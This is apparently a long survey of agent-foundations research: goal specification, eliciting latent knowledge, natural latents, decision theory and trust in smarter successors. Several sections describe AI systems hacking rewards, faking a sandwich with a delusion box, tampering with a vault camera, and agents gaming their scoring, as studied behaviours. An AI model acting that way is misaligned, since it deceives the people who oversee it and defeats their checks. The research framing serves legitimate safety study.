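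Dewey in 2011 and Hibbard in 2012 had already extended AIXI to learn a utility function over states of the world. Their agents need a way to represent those states, a prior over utility functions, and a model of how observations provide evidence about which utility function is right. Everitt and Hutter showed in 2016 that in some cases an agent can treat its reward as evidence about the right utility function instead of as the thing to maximize. Designers then don't have to specify the model of evidence by hand, but they still have to provide the representation and the prior.

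### Measuring the distance to a sandwich

Taylor and colleagues suggested defining the goal by its similarity to an example. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the state that the system then believes the world to be in becomes the goal state G. A function φ summarizes each state, which may have a huge number of variables, as a short list of numbers. The utility of a state S is minus the distance between its summary and that of G:

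U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖

The proposal depends on choosing φ so that real sandwiches end up close to G and fake ones far from it. It has to handle three states.

| State | What the system has done |
|---|---|
| A | It has put a sandwich in the room. |
| B | It has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button. |
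| C | It has unplugged the camera and the scale and plugged in a *delusion box*, a virtual reality that it programmed itself. |

A and B produce the same readings at first, but if the system moves the camera, it will see that the picture in B is paper. So if φ keeps whatever helps predict future observations, it will plausibly summarize A and B differently, and A will get the higher utility.

This does not work for C, because the system can program the delusion box so that every future action produces the same observations as it would in A. A summary chosen for its ability to predict observations then does equally well whether or not it separates the two states.

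Taylor and colleagues tried to fix this by considering the moment just before C, when the system can still back out and see that there is no sandwich. The summary of that earlier state should be far from the summary of A. If φ may change only slightly from one moment to the next, the summary of C must also be far from that of A. For example, if the earlier state's summary is 10 units from A's and one step can change the summary by at most 1 unit, then C's summary is at least 9 units from A's.

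But the guarantee weakens with every further step. After ten steps inside the delusion box, the summary could have drifted to A without a large jump. Taylor and colleagues offered the idea as a research direction and said that it still needed to be formalized and studied both theoretically and experimentally. They also noted that faking a sandwich this way is probably harder than making one. A system would have more reason to build a delusion box if its real task were very difficult, and people would most want a powerful system for such tasks.

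*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage. Taylor and colleagues used the term for a system that takes control of the mechanism that dispenses its reward, and they attributed the whole problem to the failure to specify goals about the environment. A system can also get undeserved reward without touching the mechanism. For example, a learner rewarded for its score in a video game may find a glitch that produces points and ignore the rest of the game. This can get worse as learners improve, because better learners find more glitches. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be focused mainly on how they were scored.

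### Eliciting latent knowledge

The main reformulation of these problems came from the Alignment Research Center. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best to them.

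The best-looking plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would not show this, but the predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the video correctly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called such information latent knowledge and asked how to train a model to report it.

The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. It is trained on simple situations in which people are sure what happened, in the hope that it will also answer harder questions honestly. But this training could produce either of two kinds of reporter.

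- A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- A *human simulator* takes the predicted video and the planned actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Both reporters give correct answers whenever the person is right, so they fit the training data equally well. If some labels are wrong, the human simulator fits better, because it reproduces people's mistakes. The reporters disagree about tampering that the person would miss, and people can't label those cases reliably.

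Christiano and colleagues tried to separate the reporters first with better data, then with penalties that would favour the translator. They tested each idea through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails.

| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Have a person plan the tampering and label the result, since planners know what they did. | The reporter simulates a person who checks for every trick that a human could think of. It still misses tricks based on physics that no human understands. |
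| Use AI assistants to improve human understanding first. | Gradient descent may find some facts with much less computation than it takes to explain them to people. |
| Have people adopt the best predictive model that training can find. | The model may not contain anything recognizable as a diamond, so people can't use it to label the diamond's location. |
| Penalize complicated reporters. | The translator gets more complicated as the predictor's model grows, while the simulator only has to contain the human's model. |
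| Penalize reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's calculation, where the video appears. | If a robber disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, it is settled early on that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter can stop there and say that it is. |

If people adopt the best predictive model, as proposed, they face the 2014 question again, because someone has to find the diamond in an unfamiliar model. Christiano and colleagues considered ontology identification a crucial part of the problem, but they could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They thought a clash between theories of physics, as in the diamond example, was a useful picture but unlikely to happen. They worried more about models in which some calculations match no human concept and have no short explanation.

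The breaker can reject a method for a single conceivable failure, so the counterexamples show only that these methods aren't guaranteed to work. A reporter trained in the obvious way might still be a translator, and Christiano and colleagues found this plausible at first sight. They were also more hopeful about penalizing computation time, because a simulator has to reconstruct a person's whole chain of inference to answer even a simple question, whereas a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed.

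With a reliable reporter, people could also ask whether a plan leaves a real sandwich in the room, and reject it if the answer is no, even when the plan includes a delusion box.

Other researchers have taken up the problem for existing neural networks. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* observes that the most common way to investigate what a network has encoded is to ask it in some form. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) extends the Alignment Research Center's approach as a way to supervise systems that may surpass their supervisors. In experiments of this kind, researchers can train a reporter on the labels of a poorly informed judge, then check it against better information to see whether it merely simulates that judge. This check requires them to know the right answers, so they can't use it for facts that no human knows.

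### Concepts that different models share

If different learners often arrive at the same concepts, translating between them may be easier than in the worst case. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have identified most of the possible meanings before hearing the word. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that would guarantee such agreement.

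They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a *latent variable*, a quantity that belongs to the agent's model but not to the observations. Alice's latent variable Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once Λ is known, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
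- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Measuring any sizeable region reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motion of molecules in one region gives almost no information about their motion in a distant one.

Bob may use any latent variable that also satisfies mediation. The main theorem is that Alice can be certain her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's if and only if Λ is natural. Bob's variable must carry any information that X₁ and X₂ share, and redundancy makes the value of Λ part of that information, so Bob's variable determines Λ. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his variable, so Alice can be certain only if Λ is a function of each one separately, which is the redundancy condition.

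The theorem also tolerates small errors. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, then repeats this. The second batch nearly always gives the same result as the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The coin's bias therefore determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

The assumptions are demanding. The agents have to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and for many pairs of parts no natural latent exists, even approximately. When one does exist, the agents still have to discover which words refer to it. Redundancy also fits the SmartVault poorly if the observed parts are sections of the video. A perfect fake looks real on camera, so whether the diamond is real can't be determined from either section.

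*Condensation*, a theory by Sam Eisenstat, deals with whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski's review *Condensation* explains it with the analogy of an information desk. A clerk keeps notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with any relevant tag. The aim is to minimize the text fetched, whereas ordinary data compression minimizes the total text, which can leave an unreadable jumble. Minimizing the text fetched rewards putting shared material in its own notebook, such as one on differential equations that serves questions about both fluids and populations.

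A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables match, in the sense that each concept in one, together with the more general concepts above it, determines its counterpart in the other. Imperfect condensations match approximately, but some information may end up in neighbouring concepts.

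*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* tries this on 36 points that form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones is perfectly efficient for the full set but wasteful for most smaller sets. A model with variables for the cluster centres, the group centres and the common shape of the clusters does much better on the smaller sets, though not perfectly, because a single point does not exactly determine the centre of its cluster. The summary also proves that natural latents are a special case, in which one variable holds everything the observations share.

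### Verdict

Ontology identification is *partly answered*. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem identifies a class of concepts that must have a counterpart in another agent's model, but it does not show how to find that counterpart, and nobody has shown that "diamond" belongs to the class. Researchers have *reformulated* the question twice, as the problem of getting a model to report what it represents and as the study of which concepts different learners share.

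The problem of multi-level world-models is also *partly answered*. Condensation describes models with several levels whose concepts carry over to other models of the same kind. But it starts from variables that someone has already chosen, whereas the problem in the box was to build models from sense data. Here too the question was *reformulated*, from how to construct such models to what makes one way of organizing information better than another.

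The problem of generalizable environmental goals is *partly answered*, but only because Everitt and Hutter had settled some cases by the time the agenda appeared. Their result applies once someone has supplied a representation of the world and a prior over goals, which are the hard parts of the sandwich problem. The question was *reformulated* as eliciting latent knowledge. This version requires less of the system, which only has to report whether the sandwich is real so that people can reject a fake one. But Christiano and colleagues found no training method that guarantees even an honest report.

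## Counterfactuals and updateless decision theory

An agent with a goal about the world can choose an action by calculating what would happen after each possible action and taking the one that best achieves the goal. Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that this method is incomplete for a deterministic agent in a deterministic world. Such an agent will take exactly one action, so to evaluate the others it has to describe worlds in which a fixed program gives an output that it doesn't actually give.

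The problem in the box on the theory of counterfactuals is to find a theory that yields a procedure for always identifying the best action available to a given agent in a given environment. The questions in the box on logical counterfactuals are what a different output from one program would imply about other programs, and whether anyone can formalize this satisfactorily. Soares and Fallenstein thought a general theory of counterfactuals would probably need logical counterfactuals.

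### Playing against a copy

Their example is the prisoner's dilemma between a deterministic program and an exact copy of itself. As in the earlier example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Identical programs cannot act differently here, so the only possible results are 2 each and 1 each. But because the two machines cannot physically affect each other, the program might assume that its copy cooperates with some fixed probability p, whatever it does itself. Cooperating is then worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Defecting is always better by 1, so both copies defect and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

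Decision theories differ in how they fill in the worlds where the agent acts otherwise.

| Theory | What it evaluates | Choice against an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The effects of the action, with everything it cannot physically influence held fixed | Defect |
| Evidential | What the agent should expect on learning that it has taken the action | Cooperate |
| Functional | What would follow if the agent's decision function gave this output wherever anything computes it | Cooperate |
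| Updateless | The whole policy, a rule from observations to actions, judged by the agent's prior | Cooperate |

Evidential and functional decision theory agree in the case of the copy, but they can disagree about other correlations. Suppose a gene makes people want to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking may still refuse, because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. A functional agent smokes, because its genes do not depend on the output of its decision function.

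Soares and Fallenstein asked what happens if the other program does the same thing only 98% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 0.98 × 2 = 1.96 and defecting is worth 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 3 = 1.04, so the agent cooperates. It would cooperate at any rate of agreement above 75%.

An agent using functional decision theory needs to know why the programs agree. If the other player is a copy on hardware that fails 2% of the time, a different output from the function would change both players' moves. If the other player is an unrelated program that has happened to agree in 98 games out of 100, a different output might change only the agent's own move. Demski and Garrabrant considered whether an agent's "logical control" over similar programs should fall sharply as the correlation weakens, but they could not say how this would work. A theory of logical counterfactuals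 would have to include a rule for how much control the agent has.

### Choosing before the coin lands

Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* in 2009. Its best-known test is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described the same year. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails.

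Suppose the coin lands tails. An agent that updates on this sees a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An updateless agent picks the policy π with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and U(w, π) is the utility there of an agent with that policy. It therefore pays on tails, although it can see that the coin has already landed.

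Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent game that requires only a good judge of character. Alice gets a card that is high or low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob understands her reasoning, so if she would show a low card, he knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says ½ every time and she loses 25 cents. To keep a high card secret, she must be willing to hide a low one, even though showing it would cost her nothing.

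Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented functional decision theory in 2017. In the form they prefer, it also chooses whole policies, and Dai regards it as a variant of his updateless decision theory. Both theories need someone to supply U(w, π), which is hard when w contains other programs that resemble the agent.

### Cooperation by proof

A program can predict how another program will behave by proving something about its source code. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that read each other's code before playing the game once. Earlier researchers had described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector, but it also defects against a program that differs from it only by a single comment.

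*FairBot* cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need the other to cooperate first, so one might expect neither to find a proof.

In fact they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

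1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
3. Peano arithmetic can prove step 2 from the source code. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B", and both programs find the proof.

Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and for some that search for proofs in different formal systems.

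The result depends on which action requires a proof. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect will defect against each other, even though this rule seems more trusting. The proof is the same argument with the two actions exchanged.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could defect and get 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. Before cooperating, PrudentBot requires a further proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and no program can exploit it. PrudentBot has to look for the further proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. This is because FairBot defects against a program that always defects when there is no proof that the program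 cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't rule out such a proof without establishing its own consistency.

These programs search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limited the search to proofs shorter than k characters. If k is very small, neither program can prove anything and both defect. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which implies that the programs cooperate once k is large enough. He reported that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict what the programs would do, and that all of them were wrong at first.

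Nobody knows how large k has to be. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and says that a bound with explicit constants would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A first step, still unfinished, is to check whether a particular proof system satisfies one of the conditions of Critch's theorem.

In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues expressed the theory in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, they proved only that dependence. They also settled what happens when a bounded FairBot meets the more trusting program, a question that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.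 The exchange also turns each program into the other, so they must take opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the other program cooperates.

Other researchers have programs simulate each other instead of searching for proofs. To stop the simulations from running forever, each program sometimes acts without simulating. Suppose it cooperates without simulating 5% of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate, after an average of 20 nested runs. A constant defector gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 against this program, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. Levine notes that supporters of this approach consider it more robust than the one based on Löb's theorem.

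All these results require programs to have information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the opponent observes, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both players defect.

FairBot shows that an agent can benefit from its resemblance to others without deciding what counts as a copy. But it follows a fixed rule and never compares the consequences of its two actions, so it is not the general procedure MIRI wanted.

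### Five dollars or ten

A more general agent could search for proofs of statements such as "if I take this action, I get this much", and then act on them. Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail even when an agent is just choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to x and taking the $10 leads to y, with x greater than y. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

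Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". Suppose P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is true because the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, it is true. The agent's formal system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Given enough time to search, the agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

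Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its conclusion about the $10 is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. Checking short proofs first helps in this simple case, but if the payoffs come from a more complicated program, the spurious proof may be shorter than the non-spurious one.

The usual fix is the *chicken rule*, which makes an agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can then never prove that it won't take an action, which blocks the spurious proofs.

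Sam Eisenstat found a problem that defeats this repair, and Abram Demski explains it in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge, worth 10, or wade through a stream, worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge, and the outcome is worth −10. In one version, the agent uses probabilities that respect every proof. It crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing, which is a form of the chicken rule, and otherwise chooses the action with the higher expected utility. The troll counts only the chicken rule as a bad reason.

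The agent can reason as follows. Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10. Crossing then has a lower expected utility than wading, so if the agent crosses, the chicken rule must have made it cross. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing leads to −10. This proves that if the claim "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true, so by Löb's theorem the claim is provable. The agent becomes certain that crossing would lead to −10, so it wades.

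The agent refuses to cross because its argument treats the explosion as certain, not because it is being cautious. If it weighed a 99.9% chance of crossing safely against a 0.1% chance of disaster, crossing would have an expected value of 9.98. The same argument would lead it to refuse even if the explosion lowered its utility by only a millionth of a unit.

One commenter on the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because an agent that proves it is safe to cross has proved its own consistency and so must be inconsistent. Demski granted that the answer was not obvious, but compared the agent to a chess player who refuses to consider a move because only a madman would play it. The player can't know whether the move is mad without first working out what would happen if a sane person played it.

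### Putting probabilities in place of proofs

Logical induction gave MIRI's researchers another tool. In his January 2017 slides, Critch wrote that he had not expected a solution like it for at least a decade, and that the same approach might also solve decision theory and logical counterfactuals. The natural design is an agent that uses a logical inductor to estimate its expected utility conditional on taking each action. The agent has no proof of what it will choose while it deliberates, so it need not treat the alternatives as impossible.

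But as the agent learns its own habits, the probability of its unusual actions approaches zero. The probability of outcome B given action A is P(A and B) / P(A), which becomes 0/0 if the agent is certain not to take action A. If the agent is almost certain, it is a ratio of two tiny numbers that experience does little to correct. Suppose "the agent takes the $10" and "the agent takes the $10 and gets nothing" are both priced at 0.1 cents. The agent then expects to get nothing if it takes the $10, so it keeps taking the $5. A trader who knows better can't profit from betting on what would happen if the agent took the $10, because that never gets tested.

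An agent's uncertainty about its own hardware doesn't solve this. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and thinks it would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects the right path to go badly because it would be malfunctioning, so it never takes that path.

*Exploration* forces the agent to take each action occasionally at random, so that it learns what the action does. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it may treat those occasions as a separate case. Even then, it learns only what happens when it takes the action unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not predict or punish a rare random theft, but won't hire an applicant whose policy is to steal.

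Exploration also misleads an agent that plays the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. If both normally cooperate but explore independently, an agent that defects while exploring usually gets 3, because its copy is still cooperating. Both learn that defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2, so both start to defect.

A logical inductor that explores can also fail at Troll Bridge, if the troll treats exploration as a bad reason for crossing. It may cross successfully for a long time and learn that the bridge is safe, but according to the post, it eventually finds the argument from Löb's theorem and stops crossing. One could block the argument by making the agent's beliefs respond only loosely to proofs. But traders can make a riskless profit from a market that underprices a proved sentence, so the better result at the bridge is the only reason to want such beliefs.

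Updatelessness raises a separate problem when an agent is uncertain about mathematics. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin, and asks for $100 if the digit is even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit should want to be the kind that pays, for the same reason as with the coin. But once it calculates that the digit is even, the world in which it would have won $10,000 is logically impossible. To pay anyway, the agent has to judge its policy by the beliefs it held before the calculation.

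It is unclear which earlier beliefs the agent should use. Working out what a policy leads to is a calculation, so an agent that ignores all its calculations can't evaluate any policy. Very early beliefs can be absurd, since the theorems on logical induction don't constrain them, and late beliefs already include the digit. Demski and Garrabrant listed this problem, *logical updatelessness*, as open, and noted that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

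Later work on updateless agents has not removed this difficulty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched conditions under which several versions of updateless expected utility maximizers would keep their properties over time.

### Objections to functional decision theory

Functional and updateless decision theory sometimes recommend an action that the agent knows will leave it worse off. Their supporters and philosophical critics mainly disagree about whether this is a fault. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* starts from the standard view that it can be better to be irrational. In his first example, a blackmailer threatens to reveal a man's indiscretion, which would hurt both of them. Paying is better for the man than exposure. But if people knew he would refuse anyway, nobody would blackmail him. On the standard view, this shows that a reputation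 for refusing is useful, not that it is rational to refuse once the threat arrives.

Schwarz also described a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. His father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than never exist. So the theory tells him to have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that.

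William MacAskill gave a starker case in 2019. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free but holds a bomb if a long-dead predictor expected the agent to take the right box. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. The agent can see the bomb in the left box and has a note from the predictor saying she predicted it would take the right one. Under functional decision theory, the agent should still take the left box and burn to death.

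Defenders reply that one should judge the policy. An agent that always takes the left box almost never finds a bomb there, while one that always takes the right box pays $100 every time. By this standard, taking the left box is better unless the agent values its life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill objects that the agent can see the bomb, so it isn't choosing a policy in ignorance. Comparing how well the two kinds of agent do can't settle the dispute, because the result depends on whether one counts every world the agent might have been in or only those that fit what it now sees. The defence is more persuasive for an engineer, who has to choose a design before knowing what the system will encounter, than for an agent that has already seen the bomb.

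MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. He imagined a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever a familiar one doesn't, and omits it whenever the familiar one shows it. Whether the two compute the same function depends on whether the foreign sign means the opposite of the familiar one. This objection matters more to the agenda than the bomb example does, because applying functional decision theory requires knowing which other objects would change along with the agent's output. Proof-based agents partly avoid the objection, since FairBot has to prove only what its opponent does, not that the two run the same algorithm.

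Wei Dai himself wrote in 2023 that his line of thought had made decision theory more puzzling, and that he wasn't sure it was on the right track. He listed problems that he had mostly stopped working on and considered largely unsolved:

- People seem to have *indexical values*, such as caring more about themselves than about an exact copy. Updateless decision theory assumes them away.
- Agents may race to commit themselves before their rivals do, and the race can extend to who calculates less before committing.
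- Approaches to *anthropic reasoning*, which concerns what one's own existence is evidence of, turn into differences of preference, and it is unclear where the preferences come from.
- A minority of causal agents can do better than the updateless majority.
- People can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about correlations between their choices and other people's.
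- Nobody has settled how to define logical counterfactuals, or whether the definitions would lead to reasonable decisions.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the problem of the causal minority. Suppose 90% of a large population is updateless and the rest is causal, players meet at random, and no one can tell who is who. If the updateless players cooperate, they get an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, while the causal players defect and get 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. The updateless players would get only 1 if they all defected, so cooperating is still their best common policy. But in a population where successful strategies spread, the updateless players would gradually disappear.

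### Whether a theory of logical counterfactuals is needed

Demski saw Troll Bridge as a reason to want "a full account of logical counterfactuals", because the chicken rule blocks one kind of bad proof but allows another. He also acknowledged that the problem might be too hard, and that agents might have to remain vulnerable to it.

Several lines of research try to do without such an account. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's bounded agents learn what to choose by testing hypotheses about rewards, and the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues treat their own actions as evidence. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case, and assume that they would get an infinite reward if they ever proved a prediction about themselves wrong. Suppose a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a further $1,000 on the table.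 The agent considers each possible prediction, and because of the infinite reward, the worst case is never a wrong one. It therefore expects $1,000,000 if it leaves the $1,000 and only $1,000 if it takes it. The assumption works less well for predictions about situations that the agent never reaches, because the agent can't prove those predictions wrong.

These approaches replace the missing theory with other assumptions. An agent that learns by testing still faces the security guard's problem, and how embedded agents behave towards their copies depends on the agents' priors. The approaches are promising for agents that face similar decisions many times, but much less so for agents that predict one another and decide only once.

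The question might also be ill-posed. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the right answers look obvious from outside because whoever writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the world and can substitute different agents. An agent inside the world can't observe how outcomes depend on its choice. They consider whether no counterfactuals are "correct", but reply that people do somehow manage to take the $10, and that calling counterfactuals subjective doesn't explain how.

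If the procedure has to be a program, at least part of what the agenda asked for is impossible. For any program that recommends one of two actions to an agent in an environment, there could be an environment that runs the same program on the agent and itself, and pays $10 only for the action the program doesn't recommend. The program's recommendation would be wrong in that environment. A workable theory therefore has to exclude some environments, and researchers have not agreed on which ones it may fairly exclude. This argument rules out a procedure that succeeds in every environment, but it doesn't show that picking the $5 bill is unavoidable.

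### Verdict

The question of counterfactuals is *partly answered*. Updateless decision theory identifies the best policy when someone specifies how outcomes depend on policies, and proof-based agents with the chicken rule can handle the choice between two bills. No theory covers both Troll Bridge and decisions that depend on unfinished calculations. Researchers have *reformulated* the question and now ask which policies an agent would endorse in advance, and how it can learn the value of its options.

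The problem of logical counterfactuals is *open*. Researchers who accept the idea agree only that exact copies would act alike, which Soares and Fallenstein already assumed when they posed the problem. Nobody has a satisfactory rule for programs that are merely similar. Researchers have also *reformulated* the problem, mainly as the study of what programs can prove or simulate about one another. That work has produced theorems, including some in 2026, because it deals with what another program will do rather than what it would have done.

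## Trust in smarter successors

An updateless agent tries to choose its policy in advance. This is hardest when the agent will build, or turn itself into, something more intelligent, because it can't foresee what its successor will think of. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might well reach superintelligence by specifying a generally intelligent system that then builds a superintelligent one. The safety of the superintelligent system would depend on how well the first system reasons about it.

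### The Vingean principle

If a parent agent could compute what its successor would do in every situation, it could do the same things itself, so the successor would not be smarter. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the *Vingean principle*, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had emphasized how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human agents. The question in the box on Vingean reflection is how agents can reliably reason about smarter agents without violating the principle.

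A parent AI has to judge a smarter successor by its general properties because it can't predict exactly what the successor will do. Similarly, chess programmers can be confident that their program will beat them without being able to predict its moves. Soares and Fallenstein contrasted a military drone with an AI general. Existing verification methods could show that the drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war would come up with strategies that nobody had listed.

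Fallenstein and Soares wrote a separate report on the problem. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes their reasoning. The usual framework of expected utility maximization does not reflect the Vingean principle, so they turned to agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. A proof can cover every action of a certain kind without listing the actions. They thought real agents were unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning available.

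### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent runs a power station and reasons in a formal theory T, which includes arithmetic and a description of the station. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe. It is considering handing control to a faster program that follows the same rule and also reasons in T.

1. The parent reads the successor's source code and proves that the successor will take an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
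2. The parent does not know which action the successor will choose.
3. To conclude that the choice will be safe, the parent needs the principle "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every b that the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this principle for a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe.

The parent could therefore approve the successor only by proving the safety of every action the successor might take, which is the work it wanted to delegate. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. The boxed question on this problem is how agents can become highly confident in agents that reason similarly, without running into paradoxes of self-reference.

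Adding the missing principle as an axiom makes the agent's theory inconsistent. If a theory contains the axiom "whatever this theory proves is true", it proves "if this theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem it then proves 0 = 1, and from that contradiction it can prove any statement. The agent could therefore prove that any successor was safe, including one that would blow up the station.

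### Partial remedies

An agent can safely trust a successor that reasons in a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be an ordinary theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. The hundredth successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve anything like itself. Each successor also reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, even though the process is supposed to be self-improvement.

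One of Open Philanthropy's advisers suggested making the chain as long as necessary. Soares replied that this helps "in a sense", but that MIRI was not planning to run such agents, and its concern was not a reluctance to "pick a big number". He saw the obstacle as a symptom of a deeper problem, that the best models of abstract reasoning could not handle reasoning about themselves. His reply explains why the obstacle interested MIRI, but it does not refute the adviser's practical point, since an engineer who needed a million generations could start with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀. The adviser had also suggested that an agent might improve some of its parts while preserving weak safety properties in those parts. Soares said MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help.

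A chain of theories can also go on forever, with each theory trusting the next. Such a chain can be consistent, but it leads to the *procrastination paradox*, which Yudkowsky described in 2013. An agent has to press a button on some day, and it doesn't matter which. On the first day it considers leaving the job to its later self. That later self will act only on a proof that its action leads to the button being pressed, and the agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button, although each day it proves that the button will be pressed.

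MIRI's researchers found a partial way around both problems, called *parametric polymorphism*. They added to the theory a symbol κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number, and a limited axiom of trust. Under this axiom, if κ is above 0 and the theory proves a claim about κ, then the claim is true of κ − 1.

This axiom does not lead to a contradiction. If κ is 0, it asserts nothing, so everything the theory proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the axiom true for κ = 1, which makes it true for κ = 2, and so on.

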